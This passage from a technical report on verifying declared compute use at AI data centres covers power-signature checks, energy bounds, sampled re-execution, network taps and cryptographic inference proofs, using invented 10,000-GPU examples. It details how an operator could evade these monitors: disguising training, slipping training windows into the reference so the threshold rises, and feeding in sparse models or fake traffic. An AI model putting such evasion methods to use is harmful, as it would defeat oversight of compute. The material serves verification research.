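For declared work in a 16-bit format, Kimpson and colleagues measured 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation on the A100. The overhead varied by up to 41 watts. The hidden operations that needed the least energy used 0.51 picojoules each, in an 8-bit format that runs twice as fast. With these figures, the energy limit is about 2.14 times the declared share of capacity, plus 0.26. The table gives both limits as multiples of what the chip could do in the declared format.

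| Declared share of capacity | Energy limit | Capacity limit | Hidden work the meter cannot exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
| 42% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 2.18 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The worst case is 1.16, where the two limits meet. In that case, the verifier could not rule out that the chip had performed more hidden operations than it could perform in the declared format if it did nothing else. This case is also common. The earlier examples assume that training reaches 40% of a chip's top speed, and a chip that did only its declared training at that speed would be almost exactly at this point.

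The bound may be too pessimistic, because it assumes that declared work, hidden work and overhead can all use as little energy as possible at the same time. To test how much of this bound an operator could reach in practice, Kimpson and colleagues ran pairs of jobs with nearly equal energy, one honest and one containing hidden work. They hid up to 0.41 of a machine, so the true worst case for the A100 lies between 0.41 and 1.16. Even 0.41 is large compared with the invented company's night training, which takes a quarter of the available chip-hours at 40% of top speed and so uses only 0.10 of the company's capacity.

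More information can tighten the bound. If the verifier knows that the hidden work uses a 16-bit format, as Kimpson and colleagues expect for serious training, it falls from 1.16 to 0.66. Under their strongest set of restrictions, it falls to 0.059, which would be low enough to expose the night training. These restrictions are demanding:

- The verifier re-runs the declared work to measure its energy, and its own chips closely match the operator's.
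- It also knows the clock speed of the operator's chips and where they kept their data during the work. No deployable method can yet establish the clock speed, and without it the bound remains at about 1.
- Each hidden operation uses at least as much energy as in two samples of language-model computation that Kimpson and colleagues measured.
- The chips are warm and already loaded with data, which narrows the range of overhead.

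All these figures come from individual A100s, and Kimpson and colleagues read the energy from the chip's own counter instead of from an external meter. Nobody has worked out the bound for a site with thousands of chips, where the operator can choose how to divide the declared work among them.

The assumption that the declared work actually ran matters even more in practice. If the chatbot company invented customer traffic to account for its busy nights, training could use all the energy set aside for the declared inference. The total might then be normal, and neither 1.16 nor 0.059 would apply. A verifier has to confirm that the declared work took place before drawing conclusions from the remaining energy.

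### Where to put the meter

A cluster at Meta shows roughly how many meters a large site would need. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes 83,000 GPUs in five buildings that together use about 150 megawatts. Grid electricity reaches 60 main switchboards, passes through smaller switchboards to panels of up to 197.5 kilowatts each, and then goes to the racks. The GPUs fill about 2,300 racks, with 36 in each.

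None of the studies gives a price for monitoring a site, so the number of meters is the best available guide to relative cost.

| Position | Meters for Meta's cluster | Access needed | What it could establish | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | About 83,000 for full coverage | Inside every server, probably with continuous supervision on site | Whether a particular chip is training, within seconds | 97% accuracy on one H200 |
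| Rack | About 2,300 | The power supply of each rack | Which racks share a training rhythm, and how much energy each uses | None of these studies tested it |
| Facility | 60 at the main switchboards | Electrical rooms, without opening any computers | Whether a large part of the site is training in step, and a loose limit on total work | At least 96% detection in simulation; energy limits from single A100s |

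Facility meters are the obvious place to start at a site that should be running only inference, because they are few and easy to guard, and they do not expose the inside of the servers. Their energy totals are less precise because they include cooling. Ardestani and colleagues set aside about a tenth of each switchboard's power for cooling and similar equipment, and found that hot weather could briefly push demand above that reserve.

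A meter closer to the racks would remove much of this uncertainty and could help locate the chips behind an alarm. Ardestani and colleagues found that the racks' built-in power supplies consistently overreported power, and that sensors on the panels were more accurate. A verifier should therefore fit its own meters, even where the operator offers readings from existing equipment. The cluster would need at least 760 panels to carry its 150 megawatts, so metering panels would take about a third as many meters as metering racks.

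Chip probes are too intrusive to cover a whole site but could be useful for sampling. If 5% of a site's chips were secretly training, probes on 50 randomly chosen chips would have a 92% chance of including at least one of them. Inspectors would have to move the probes without warning, because the operator could keep its training away from probes that stayed in one place. The probe that Gargiulo and Kulp used does not register slow changes in current, so it can help to identify the work, but the verifier would need another meter to measure the energy.

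## Comparing measurements with the declared profile

Some fields of an operational profile are easy to compare with measurements. The operator in the 10,000-GPU example declared an average of 8.8 megawatts, give or take 5%, so any monthly average between about 8.4 and 9.2 megawatts would be acceptable. The workload class is harder to check because a few seconds of current readings are not labeled with the type of workload that produced them, so the verifier needs a method for deciding whether the readings fit the declared class.

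### Classifiers and signature checks

A classifier tests whether a chip's activity is of a prohibited kind, such as training, while a signature check tests whether it is the work the operator declared. Suppose the chatbot company spent its nights mining cryptocurrency instead of training a model. A classifier built to detect training should not flag the mining, but a signature check should, because mining does not look like serving a chatbot.

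A classifier learns from labelled examples of permitted and prohibited work, which the verifier can produce on its own chips. It outputs a probability, and the user sets the threshold for an alarm. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator searching for secret training to choose a low threshold and accept more false alarms. A cloud company would probably choose a high one, so that it rarely bothers honest customers.

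The operator's chips, software and disguises may all differ from the examples. Scher and Thiergart suggest signature checks to address this. Inspectors get temporary access to the operator's code, confirm that the chips are doing permitted work, and record the measurements that work produces. After that, the verifier needs only the measurements. Disguising training also becomes harder, because the hidden work must look like one particular chatbot, not just unlike training. Kimpson notes that Baker and colleagues propose a compromise in which the verifier records permitted work on its own hardware. This needs less access to the operator's chips, but the recordings must then be valid for chips other than those they were made on.

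An alarm from a signature check means only that the chip did something undeclared. In Kimpson's experiment, ordinary training, hidden training and non-AI work all received similar scores, so a higher score did not indicate training. The check also flagged a run that went through the steps of training but discarded every update, leaving the model unchanged. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation and may turn out to be an honest mistake. A classifier's alarm is more specific but can also mislead, as it did in Kimpson and colleagues' simulated facility when loads imitated training.

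Silence from a signature check means that the activity resembled the declared work. It does not show that customers received any answers.

A signature check also needs a complete list of permitted work. Under an inference-only rule, the operator can provide this list by declaring every model it serves. A research team that tries new experiments every day cannot easily provide one. In the 10,000-GPU example, serving, misuse classifiers and idle time make up 75% of the chip-hours and would suit a signature check, provided the operator says which chips do which work. The other 25% is training and research, where making new recordings for every experiment would be impractical.

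### Building a signature check

Researchers have long been able to recognise programs by their power draw. Copos and Peisert (2020), in *Catch Me If You Can*, identified programs running on a whole rack of scientific computers with a single power sensor. Their operator was not trying to hide anything, however, and Kimpson found no earlier test of a signature check that used measurements from outside the chip. His experiment and Scher and Thiergart's proposal together suggest this procedure:

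1. Record every declared workload in several sessions on different days, with inspectors watching.
2. Fit a model to part of the recordings, so that it can score how unlike the declared work a new measurement is.
3. Use the rest of the recordings to set the score above which the check flags a measurement.
4. Raise an alarm only after several flags close together.
5. Test the monitor on declared work it has not seen and on work that the verifier knows to be training.

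The first step may be the hardest, because the operator controls the chips during the recording and the inspectors must be sure that the code they read is the code that is running. Kimpson compares this to verifying nuclear warheads against a template, where inspectors must first establish that the template is genuine. Privacy is easier to protect. Scher and Thiergart point out that answering questions about sport should produce much the same sensor readings as answering questions about cybersecurity, so the operator can use harmless prompts while inspectors are present.

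For the second step, Kimpson cut the current readings into five-second windows and reduced each to 25 features, none of which depends on the absolute strength of the current. He then fitted an isolation forest to 680 windows of declared work. The forest is a collection of 500 trees, each of which repeatedly splits the windows at random values of random features. An unusual window ends up alone after fewer splits than a typical one, so the number of splits gives a score for how unusual a window is.

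He set the threshold on 340 other windows, half of them decode and half idle, which together last about 28 minutes. The verifier chooses an allowance, the share of these honest windows that it is willing to flag, and sorts their scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score at this position:

position = 1 + (1 − allowance) × (number of windows − 1)

With an allowance of 5%, the threshold's position is 1 + 0.95 × 339 = 323.05. This is just above the 323rd score, so the remaining 17 windows, 5% of the total, exceed the threshold. In Kimpson's recordings, the threshold was 0.629. The windows used to fit the model would be a poor basis for the threshold, because the model would tend to give them lower scores than new windows from equally honest operation.

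One flagged window is weak evidence if the verifier expects to flag one honest window in 20. Kimpson's monitor therefore scored a new window every second and raised an alarm when it had flagged three of the last five. If flags were independent, an honest operator would trigger the alarm in only about one in 860 groups of five windows. But neighbouring windows share four of their five seconds, so flags tend to cluster, and the rule prevents fewer false alarms than this calculation suggests.

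### What Kimpson's check detected

Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one Nvidia H200. All the AI work used a model with 168 million parameters, and the declared work was decode, prefill and idle time. The signature check flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways, although it had learned from none of them. Much of this result comes from recordings that Kimpson also used while developing the check.

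A stricter test used a separate day of recordings, with 192 episodes of training hidden within declared inference. The episodes lasted from 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The recording cut four of them short, and the monitor detected all of the other 188. The median delay from the first training step to the alarm was 3 seconds, excluding the 47 episodes that began while an earlier alarm was still on.

The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for nearly all of that time. Only 28 minutes were decode, and none were prefill. The monitor raised no alarms during decode, but over such a short period this is compatible with a true rate of up to 6.3 false alarms an hour. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how often the check would interrupt a correctly declared chatbot service. Even a much lower rate could overwhelm inspectors if thousands of chips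 were monitored.

The monitor still caught all 188 episodes when Kimpson varied the allowance from 1% to 10%, and when he changed the alarm rule to anything from two flags in three windows to five in five. But the lowest score of the disguised run most like declared work was 0.658, just above the threshold of 0.629, so a slightly better disguise might have scored below the threshold. The threshold itself moved between 0.545 and 0.641 when Kimpson resampled the two recordings used to set it.

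Kimpson also built a classifier from labelled examples of training on the same chip, the most favourable conditions for a classifier. It too detected all 188 episodes, but raised three false alarms in the 28 minutes of decode. The advantage of signature checks is that the verifier needs less knowledge in advance; the experiment does not show that they detect more training. Classifiers did worse when Kimpson fitted two of them to recordings by Gargiulo and Kulp. One caught all three runs of a particular disguise but labelled every window of declared prefill as training, while the other flagged little prefill but missed one of the runs completely. A verifier could not have told from how each classifier was built which mistake it would make.

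### Loud and silent failures

Kimpson then deliberately damaged the reference to see how the check would fail. He calls a failure loud if declared work sets off alarms, since the verifier can see that something is wrong. In a silent failure, the monitor misses hidden training and raises no alarms on declared work either.

Inspectors could accidentally make the monitor useless in a way that is easy to notice. This could happen if the operator declares decode, prefill and idle time, but the inspectors record only decode. When Kimpson built a reference this way, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the chip was idle.

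A small change made this failure silent. Kimpson kept the model that had learned only from decode, but added idle time to the recordings that set the threshold. The model had not been trained on idle chips, so it gave the idle windows high scores. These windows made up half of the threshold recordings, far more than the 5% allowance, so the threshold rose from 0.569 to 0.786. Hidden training now scored below the threshold, and the monitor missed all 188 episodes. It raised no alarms on decode or idle time, and it also accepted prefill, which appeared in neither part of the reference. The absence of alarms on a workload therefore doesn't prove that the inspectors recorded it.

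An operator could cause a silent failure deliberately by training during the recordings. Kimpson added 18 windows of ordinary training to the 340 that set the threshold, which made training just over 5% of the total. The check then missed the whole of the disguised run that most resembled declared work. Those 18 windows last only 90 seconds, so inspectors would need to watch the recordings without a break. A larger allowance offers some protection but flags more honest work. It took 38 windows to defeat the check at a 10% allowance and only 4 at 1%.

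When 50 of the 730 recorded windows used to fit the model contained training, the check no longer flagged any full fine-tuning (further training that adjusts all of a model's parameters), because the model had learned to treat it as declared work. The check still flagged every window of a lighter kind of fine-tuning that adjusts only a small set of added parameters.

### Testing the monitor with known training

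A verifier can check for silent failures by giving the monitor measurements of known training work. Kimpson calls this a positive control. The measurements can be recordings from the same chip, so the verifier does not have to interrupt the service for every test.

This test easily exposes the mistake with idle time. The working monitor flagged 100% of known training, while the monitor with the inflated threshold flagged 0.17%. The test does not expose the other mistake, which left 18 windows of training in the threshold recordings. The monitor with that mistake still flagged more than 99.66% of ordinary training and would have passed, even though it missed the disguised run. Ordinary training differs so much from the declared work that it still exceeds a moderately raised threshold.

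If training has contaminated the model itself, whether a test detects this depends on the kind of training the verifier uses. Testing with full fine-tuning, but not the lighter kind, would have exposed Kimpson's contaminated model. Verifiers should therefore test with several kinds of training, including some that resemble the declared work as closely as hidden training might. This weakens the main advantage of a signature check, because someone must still produce examples of disguised training, if only for testing. The tests also cannot cover a disguise that nobody has thought of.

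Inspectors could supplement the tests with some easy precautions. They can confirm that every workload in the threshold recordings is also in those used to fit the model, which would have prevented the mistake with idle time. They could also calculate a threshold for each workload separately and investigate large differences. Kimpson did not try this, but the difference would probably have been obvious, since his threshold was 0.569 without idle time and 0.786 with it. He does consider screening the recordings with a classifier built elsewhere, but his best candidate was the one that labelled all prefill as training, so it would have rejected honest recordings.

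### When the declared work changes

Over five days, the signature of decode hardly changed. Kimpson's check flagged 5 of 850 decode windows, and each was the first window of a run. Idle time was less consistent. The check flagged 0.1% of it one day and 9% the next.

A reference from a single session did much worse. In a rougher test, Kimpson built the reference from ten decode windows recorded over about four minutes. On average, such a reference flagged 11% of the other windows from the same run and 29% of decode windows from other days. The procedure therefore calls for several sessions, although five days of measurements on one chip cannot show how long a good reference would last.

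A real service's workload changes much more than Kimpson's did. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) covers 6.1 billion requests to a platform that hosts thousands of models. Between April 2025 and April 2026, the median answer shrank from a few hundred tokens to fewer than 100, while prompts stayed about the same length. Prefill therefore became a larger part of the work. Two DeepSeek models dominated the early months, but their share declined as customers moved to newer models. A reference from the first month would have omitted many of the models in use a year later.

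Demand also varies within a day on some services. Nixon and colleagues found that traffic peaked in the afternoon and evening, Universal Time, and fell at night and on weekends. *FineServe*, a study of another global platform, found no pronounced daily cycle. Inspectors should therefore use each service's history to choose recording times, so that the reference includes its busiest and quietest hours.

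A few customers can cause much of the variation. *ServeGen* (2025), which analyses billions of requests to a large cloud provider, attributes most of the bursts and shifts in request length to several top clients and finds that most others behave predictably. An operator could warn the verifier when a very large customer arrives or leaves, without reporting on its other customers.

Scher and Thiergart say that inspectors need renewed access to the code whenever the operator introduces a type of work with its own signature. Nobody has tested a schedule for renewing access on a live service, but the results so far suggest the following rules.

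| Change | Why it matters | Response |
|---|---|---|
| New model, number format or number of chips per model | Each version may have its own signature | Record it before the service starts |
| Update to the serving software | It may change how the chips divide their time between prefill and decode | Record a short sample, score it with the old reference, and record fully if flags exceed the allowance |
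| Lasting shift in the length of prompts or answers | The balance of prefill and decode moves | As for a software update |
| Ordinary daily or weekly cycle | Demand returns to levels the inspectors have already recorded | None, if the reference covers busy and quiet hours |
| New type of chip or sensor | All the scores may move; Kimpson warns that even a different recorder could affect idle readings | Record everything again |
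| Known training no longer sets off an alarm | The reference is faulty | Rebuild it, and count the time since the last successful test as unverified |

Frequent software updates could leave large gaps in the check. If an operator updated its software every week and inspectors needed a day to record each new version, a seventh of the chip-hours would go unchecked. The operator could reduce that share by installing each update on a few chips first and keeping the old version on the others until the inspectors had finished.

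Each update also gives a dishonest operator another chance to slip training into the reference. A verifier should never add flagged windows to it automatically, even if the operator has a plausible explanation, because a series of small additions could cause the model to stop flagging training. It is safer to keep the old reference, score the new recordings against it, and check whether the differences fit the change the operator announced. The verifier should then repeat the tests with known training.

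### From one chip to a whole service

The number of recordings could grow quickly with the number of models. *FineServe* (2026) covers 57 models on one platform over four months. If each model needed recordings of prefill and decode at three levels of demand, with three 15-minute sessions for each combination, inspectors would have to witness 57 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 0.25 hours, or about 257 hours, of chip time. Watching ten chips at once, they would need about 26 hours. The platform in Nixon and colleagues' study had more than 400 models in use on its busiest days, and the same schedule there would take more than 1,800 hours of chip time.

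Many of those models were private, and some were customers' own versions of public ones. A fine-tuned model performs much the same calculations as the original, so one recording might cover both, but nobody has tested this. Scher and Thiergart are unsure whether one model would have the same signature on 16 chips as on 128.

Kimpson recorded prefill and decode separately, but a busy chatbot may do both within the same five seconds, so the reference would have to include mixtures of the two. A more varied reference could weaken the check, because hidden training would need to resemble only one of many declared workloads. Giving each group of chips its own reference, based on the models declared for that group, should limit this problem.

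Large models run on several chips at once, but Kimpson did not test a cluster or the use of one probe for several chips. He also did not test an operator who adjusts a disguise after studying the check, and his recordings do not include the disguise that most reduced detection in earlier studies. His detection rates could therefore be higher than the check would achieve against a determined operator, even on a single H200.

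A first trial could avoid some of these complications by covering only the most popular models. Scher and Thiergart expect a large share of AI chips to run a small number of common workloads, and inspectors could match each one to its own signature. Running one of these models on a few dozen chips for several months would show how often correctly declared work sets off alarms and how soon the reference needs replacing. The verifier would have to count chip-hours used by less common models as unverified until inspectors had recorded those models.

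## Checking that the declared work ran and accounting for the rest

The invented chatbot company could use its chatbot at night to write training data for its next model, or run research agents on a lightly fine-tuned version of it. It would probably still pass a signature check, because the chips would perform much the same calculations as they do for customers. And the bound on hidden compute holds only if the declared work took place. A verifier therefore has to check that the declared work ran and then see how much chip time is left over.

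### From verified work to a residual

Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of what its chips did, the verifier confirms that the register is correct, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation:

residual = available chip-hours − verified chip-hours

The residual includes work the verifier could not check, hours with missing records and anything that failed a check. If the inventory of chips is complete and the verifier credits each job with the right number of hours, the residual is the most the operator could have hidden, but it is not evidence that the operator cheated.

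It is hard to credit a job with the right number of hours, because checking its results does not show how long the chips needed to produce them. In the earlier profile for 10,000 GPUs, the operator declares 4.32 million GPU-hours for serving 12 trillion tokens, which means the chips ran at about 15% of their top speed. If the operator could reach 20% by handling more requests together, the same tokens would need only 3.33 million GPU-hours. That would leave nearly a million GPU-hours free for other work, even if every token were genuine.

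A verifier should therefore credit a job only with the time it needs on well-run chips. Any remaining declared time belongs in the residual unless other evidence covers it, such as a signature check showing that those chips never did anything that looked like training. Estimating the best utilisation a workload can reach is an open research problem, according to Baker and colleagues. The verifier must also check that no job appears in the register twice, perhaps under two clusters.

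### Re-running random samples

The most direct check is to do some of the work again:

1. When a job finishes, the operator sends the verifier a fingerprint of its record, which contains the inputs, outputs, model, software settings and random seeds. The operator cannot change the record afterwards without changing the fingerprint.
2. The verifier later picks records at random.
3. The operator loads those records and the model into a data centre that both sides trust to keep the data secret and report the result honestly.
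4. The verifier runs the job again and compares the outputs. A record that the operator cannot produce counts as false.

If a share f of the records is false and the verifier makes n checks, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

With 1% of records false, 300 checks find at least one with a probability of about 95%. The total number of records hardly matters, so 300 checks tell the verifier as much about a billion records as about a million. The result does depend on four assumptions:

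- The operator commits to every record before it learns which ones the verifier will check.
- The verifier chooses at random, with larger jobs proportionally more likely to come up. Otherwise the operator could put all its false claims into a few enormous jobs.
- Every check of a false record exposes it. If only half of them did, the 95% would fall to 78%.
- Honest records always pass. If one in 1,000 failed by accident, an honest operator would have a 26% chance of at least one failure in 300 checks.

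If 300 checks find no false records, it is unlikely that more than 1% of the records are false. Some still could be, so a careful account would add that 1% back to the residual.

Checking inference takes little computing. If each record covers one GPU-hour of work, 300 checks take at most about 300 GPU-hours, and usually fewer, because the verifier already has the answer and can process it in a single pass instead of generating it token by token. The trusted data centre is harder to set up. Scher and Thiergart call it "a tall order" between rival states, which would have to agree on the building, the chips and the people allowed inside.

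The main weakness of re-running listed work is that it does not detect work the operator never listed. A chip serving customers handles many requests at once, and re-running the listed ones would not reveal that others had shared the chip.

### Small numerical differences

A re-run often produces slightly different numbers even when everyone is honest. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and serving software may change the order when the number of simultaneous requests changes. The difference is usually harmless, but when two candidate tokens have almost equal scores, it can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then changes too. A verifier who requires identical text would therefore reject some honest records.

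One remedy is to compare activations, the numbers a model computes internally to produce each token, and allow small differences. *TOPLOC*, presented at ICML in 2025, compresses them to 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. In its own tests, on several types of GPU, it detected every change of model, prompt or number format and raised no false alarms. The 12 trillion tokens in the profile would require about 97 terabytes of storage a month, which is easily affordable.

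A related method, Activation-DiFR, looks for models that the operator has compressed to four bits per parameter. This matters for compute accounting because compressing a model can free chip time while its answers still look normal. According to MATS, a research training programme in Berkeley, the method ranked compressed and uncompressed models correctly in over 99.9% of pairs from just two output tokens.

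Any tolerance leaves some room for cheating, so exact agreement would be better. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), which won a best-paper award at an ICML workshop, shows that differences between runs come from rounding decisions that software can predict and reproduce by simulating the GPU. If this holds for the chips and serving software that large operators use, a verifier could demand identical results without making the operator slow down its service. Simulating a GPU is probably much slower than using one, but that would be acceptable for a few hundred samples.

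### Saved training records

A training run may last for months, so repeating all of it would be impractical. The snapshots in Shavit's 2023 proposal let the verifier check parts of it instead. The operator also keeps the code, the random seeds and the order in which it used the training data. The verifier picks two snapshots, repeats the training between them and compares the result with the later one. The run's first snapshot must contain agreed random numbers or a model that the verifier has already accounted for. Otherwise the operator could start from a model it had secretly trained elsewhere.

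The compute needed for checking depends mostly on how often the operator saves a snapshot. In the profile, training takes 864,000 GPU-hours, or 1,200 chips running all month. With hourly snapshots, each check would take 1,200 GPU-hours, and 300 checks would take 360,000, or 5% of the cluster's capacity. Snapshots every ten minutes would reduce this to 60,000 GPU-hours, about what 83 chips provide in a month. But a snapshot of a model with 100 billion parameters, including the optimiser's data, takes up about 1.2 terabytes, so saving one every ten minutes would fill 5.2 petabytes in a month.

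A re-run can also succeed when the record is misleading. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might design code and data to pass partial re-execution, and they consider testing for this an unsolved problem. The verifier also can't use training records to find a second training run that the operator did not record, and has to return to the chip-hours to look for one.

### Recorded network traffic

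Network records can reveal requests missing from the operator's own log because they come from a tap on the cable. Baker and colleagues want both sides to vet such taps. A sensible procedure would be for the tap to fingerprint all traffic and send only the fingerprints to the verifier, while the operator stores the traffic itself. The verifier then names a few random periods, and the operator opens the stored data from those periods in a secure room on site. The operator has to explain any recorded answers that the declared model does not reproduce from the recorded prompts, and any traffic that belongs to no declared job.

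Text takes little storage space. The 12 trillion tokens in the profile come to about 48 terabytes a month, which fits on a handful of hard drives. Traffic between training chips is far heavier. If the declared training run made 200,000 updates, storing even one copy of the gradients from each would take 40 petabytes, more than 800 times as much. An operator could store short, randomly chosen periods of this traffic, but only if it did not know in advance which periods the verifier would want.

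Taps on the cables leaving a cluster also miss work that begins and ends inside it. For example, the company could generate synthetic data and train on it in the same building without sending out any unusual traffic. Taps between the chips would detect more. Baker and colleagues think some versions could work with existing chips, while the strongest would need redesigned hardware next to the chip. They say researchers still have to build suitable taps and find a way to prove from the traffic between chips that a cluster did only the declared work.

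### Limits on connections between chips

With a connection limit, the verifier does not need to know exactly what the chips did. The profile's limit of 4 megabytes a second for each group of 128 serving chips rules out ordinary training across groups. In 30 days, one group has 92,160 GPU-hours and could perform about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP of training by itself, so it would need more than six years to reach 10^25 FLOP. Even if the verifier learned nothing else about a group, it could therefore treat the group as a small amount of unaccounted-for compute that is hard to combine with other groups.

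Scher and Thiergart think operators could probably introduce such a limit with minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would need physical access and continued monitoring but no access to the code. The main drawback for the operator is that it could no longer move chips freely between serving and training.

The limit would be less effective against training methods that communicate less. In the earlier example of a run that exchanges gradients once every 500 updates, each group had to send 40 terabytes, which would take 116 days at 4 megabytes a second. The limit would slow such a run but not stop it. A separate cap on the month's total traffic would help. Honest serving needs on average only about a tenth of the permitted rate, so the cap could be set near that average, and sending 40 terabytes would then take more than three years.

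Connection limits also do little against hidden work that consists of generating text. A group could still generate synthetic data or run research agents, so the verifier would need re-runs or network records to rule these out.

### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof would let the verifier check an answer without seeing the model or using a trusted data centre. Anthropic released a prototype called FlashProve on 2 November 2026, built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, the provider publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that fixes the model's parameters without revealing them. After answering a request, the provider produces a proof that the committed model generated that answer. Anyone with the commitment, request, answer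 and proof can then run the check on an ordinary processor.

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a model from Meta with 400 billion parameters, of which it uses about 17 billion for each token. Help Net Security gives these figures from Anthropic:

| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the model | About 39 minutes, once for roughly 16 million requests |
| Producing proofs | About 110 tokens a second on one H100 |
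| Size of one proof | 18.78 megabytes for a request of 1,024 tokens |
| Checking one proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one |

Producing a proof takes roughly 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as processing the same prompt normally, according to Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*. That is a large improvement on earlier systems. Anthropic says one of them, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

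Proving is still far too slow for continuous use. At 110 tokens a second, proving all 12 trillion tokens in the profile would take about 30 million GPU-hours, and the whole cluster has only 7.2 million. The invented model also uses almost six times as many parameters per token as the one Anthropic tested, so it would actually need even more GPU-hours.

For a spot check, proving 300 randomly chosen requests of 1,024 tokens would take one H100 about 47 minutes at the same speed, and checking the proofs would take about an hour and a half. Proving requests one at a time may be slower. *Maverick* (2026), a paper that proposes a rival method and shares its name with Meta's model, cites 58.8 seconds for a single request, which would bring the total to about five hours. The rival method adds no work for the server, but the client has to take part while the server generates the answer, so an auditor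 who arrives a month later could not use it.

FlashProve's technical restrictions are a bigger obstacle than its speed. Infobae reports that it handles at most 1,024 tokens of context, works only for models that activate part of their network for each token, and hides the parameters but not the architecture. It also proves a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and picks tokens without randomness, while commercial services normally use floating-point arithmetic and often choose tokens at random. Ticong reports that none of 192 stored answers from ordinary inference matched the whole-number model's first choice at every position. An operator therefore could not use FlashProve to check past customer records unless it had served the whole-number version or accepted a looser check.

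Song (2026), an independent researcher, tries to remove this restriction in *FlashProve-Next*. The method leaves the normal service unchanged, records the calculation, and then proves randomly chosen parts of it within a small rounding tolerance. The overhead was still about 103 times for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, so Song suggests proving no more than 1% of answers. The default settings also allow errors in just under half of the computation behind an answer. Lowering that limit to 10% would take 2,073 samples per answer instead of 315, and 6.6 times as much work. *Sable* (2026) proves inference bit for bit, but its main proof reveals information about the model's parameters.

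None of these systems measures chip time. Song points out that a proof shows the operator holds a valid record of the calculation, but not which GPU performed it. The operator could have served its customers from unregistered chips while the registered ones trained a model. Song also describes an attack, found by other researchers, in which a large model contains so many zeros or regular patterns that running it takes very little computing. If the verifier credited such a model with the chip-hours a model of its size normally needs, the operator could use most of those hours for something else.

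Proofs about training are at an earlier stage. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, groups at the University of Birmingham and the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab discussed extending them to cover the amount of computation a training run used, which would be closer to what compute accounting needs.

### An account for 10,000 GPUs

The following account uses the invented cluster from the earlier profile, with the same declared hours. The unverified hours are assumptions about what a fairly successful verifier might fail to confirm.

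| Use | Declared GPU-hours | Main evidence | Unverified | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 4,320,000 | Re-run answers, signature check | 100,000 | Rare models without a reference |
| Misuse classifiers | 360,000 | Re-run outputs | 10,000 | Missing records |
| Training | 864,000 | Re-run segments between snapshots | 14,000 | Restarts after faults |
| Rollouts, synthetic data, agents and unplanned evaluations | 576,000 | Re-run samples, network records | 100,000 | Agents use outside tools that inspectors cannot easily re-run |
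| Safety research | 360,000 | Re-run samples | 100,000 | Short experiments with incomplete records |
| Idle, spare or under repair | 720,000 | Power readings, memory tests | 36,000 | No readings during repairs |
| Total | 7,200,000 | | 360,000 | |

The residual is 5% of the available time. If the operator used all of it for training, at 4 × 10^14 operations a second on each chip, the hidden work would come to:

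360,000 × 3,600 × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 5 × 10^23 FLOP

This is about half a percent of the 10^26 threshold. At this rate, the operator would reach the EU's 10^25 threshold in 19 months and 10^26 in 16 years. The monthly amounts have to be added together because progress on a hidden model carries over from month to month. The total also depends on the assumed speed, and a faster number format could double it.

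The 5% figure also holds only if the signature check covers the serving chips. Without that check, the verifier would have to add most of the million GPU-hours that more efficient serving could free, plus about 68,000 for the 1% of verified work that might be false despite 300 clean checks. The unaccounted-for compute would then be about 1.4 million GPU-hours, a fifth of the cluster, and the operator could reach 10^25 FLOP in five months and 10^26 FLOP in about four years.

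### Adding up many clusters

A residual that looks harmless in one cluster can be dangerous when added up across a fleet. Twenty such clusters, each with 5% of its GPU-hours unverified, would leave 7.2 million GPU-hours unverified a month, as much as one whole cluster provides. That is about 10^25 FLOP a month, or 10^26 FLOP in less than ten months.

The verifier can instead start from the threshold and work out how large a share it can afford to leave unverified:

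largest tolerable share = threshold ÷ (chips × seconds × operations per second)

For a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, a period of one year and the same speed per chip, the results are:

| Chips covered | Largest tolerable residual |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 79% |
| 200,000 | 4% |
| 1.7 million, Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in H100-equivalents | 0.5% |
| 16 million, its estimate of those operating worldwide at the end of 2025 | 0.05% |

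A verifier could leave most of one small cluster unchecked and still rule out a run of 10^26 FLOP there within a year. For a company of OpenAI's size, even a proof that accounted for 99% of its computation would not be enough to rule out such a run. Leaving less computation unaccounted for also takes more checks. Limiting the possible share of false records to 0.5% with 95% confidence takes about 600 checks that find no false records, and limiting it to 0.05% takes about 6,000. Running 6,000 checks is still practical for inference, but less so for training segments that each take hundreds of GPU-hours.

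These figures assume that somebody can combine all the unverified time, which is not always possible. Competitors are unlikely to pool their clusters for a secret training run unless a government directs them to or one customer rents chips from all of them. Some spare time is also too fragmented for training large models. A model with 100 billion parameters and the data structures needed to train it would not fit on one chip, so isolated minutes on single chips would be of little use. They could still be used to generate synthetic data, which needs very little communication between chips.

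Training a model across several clusters at once requires them to exchange gradients regularly, which network records or connection limits could expose. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each might still be able to train a model together as the technology improves, so a verifier may also have to monitor fairly small sites.

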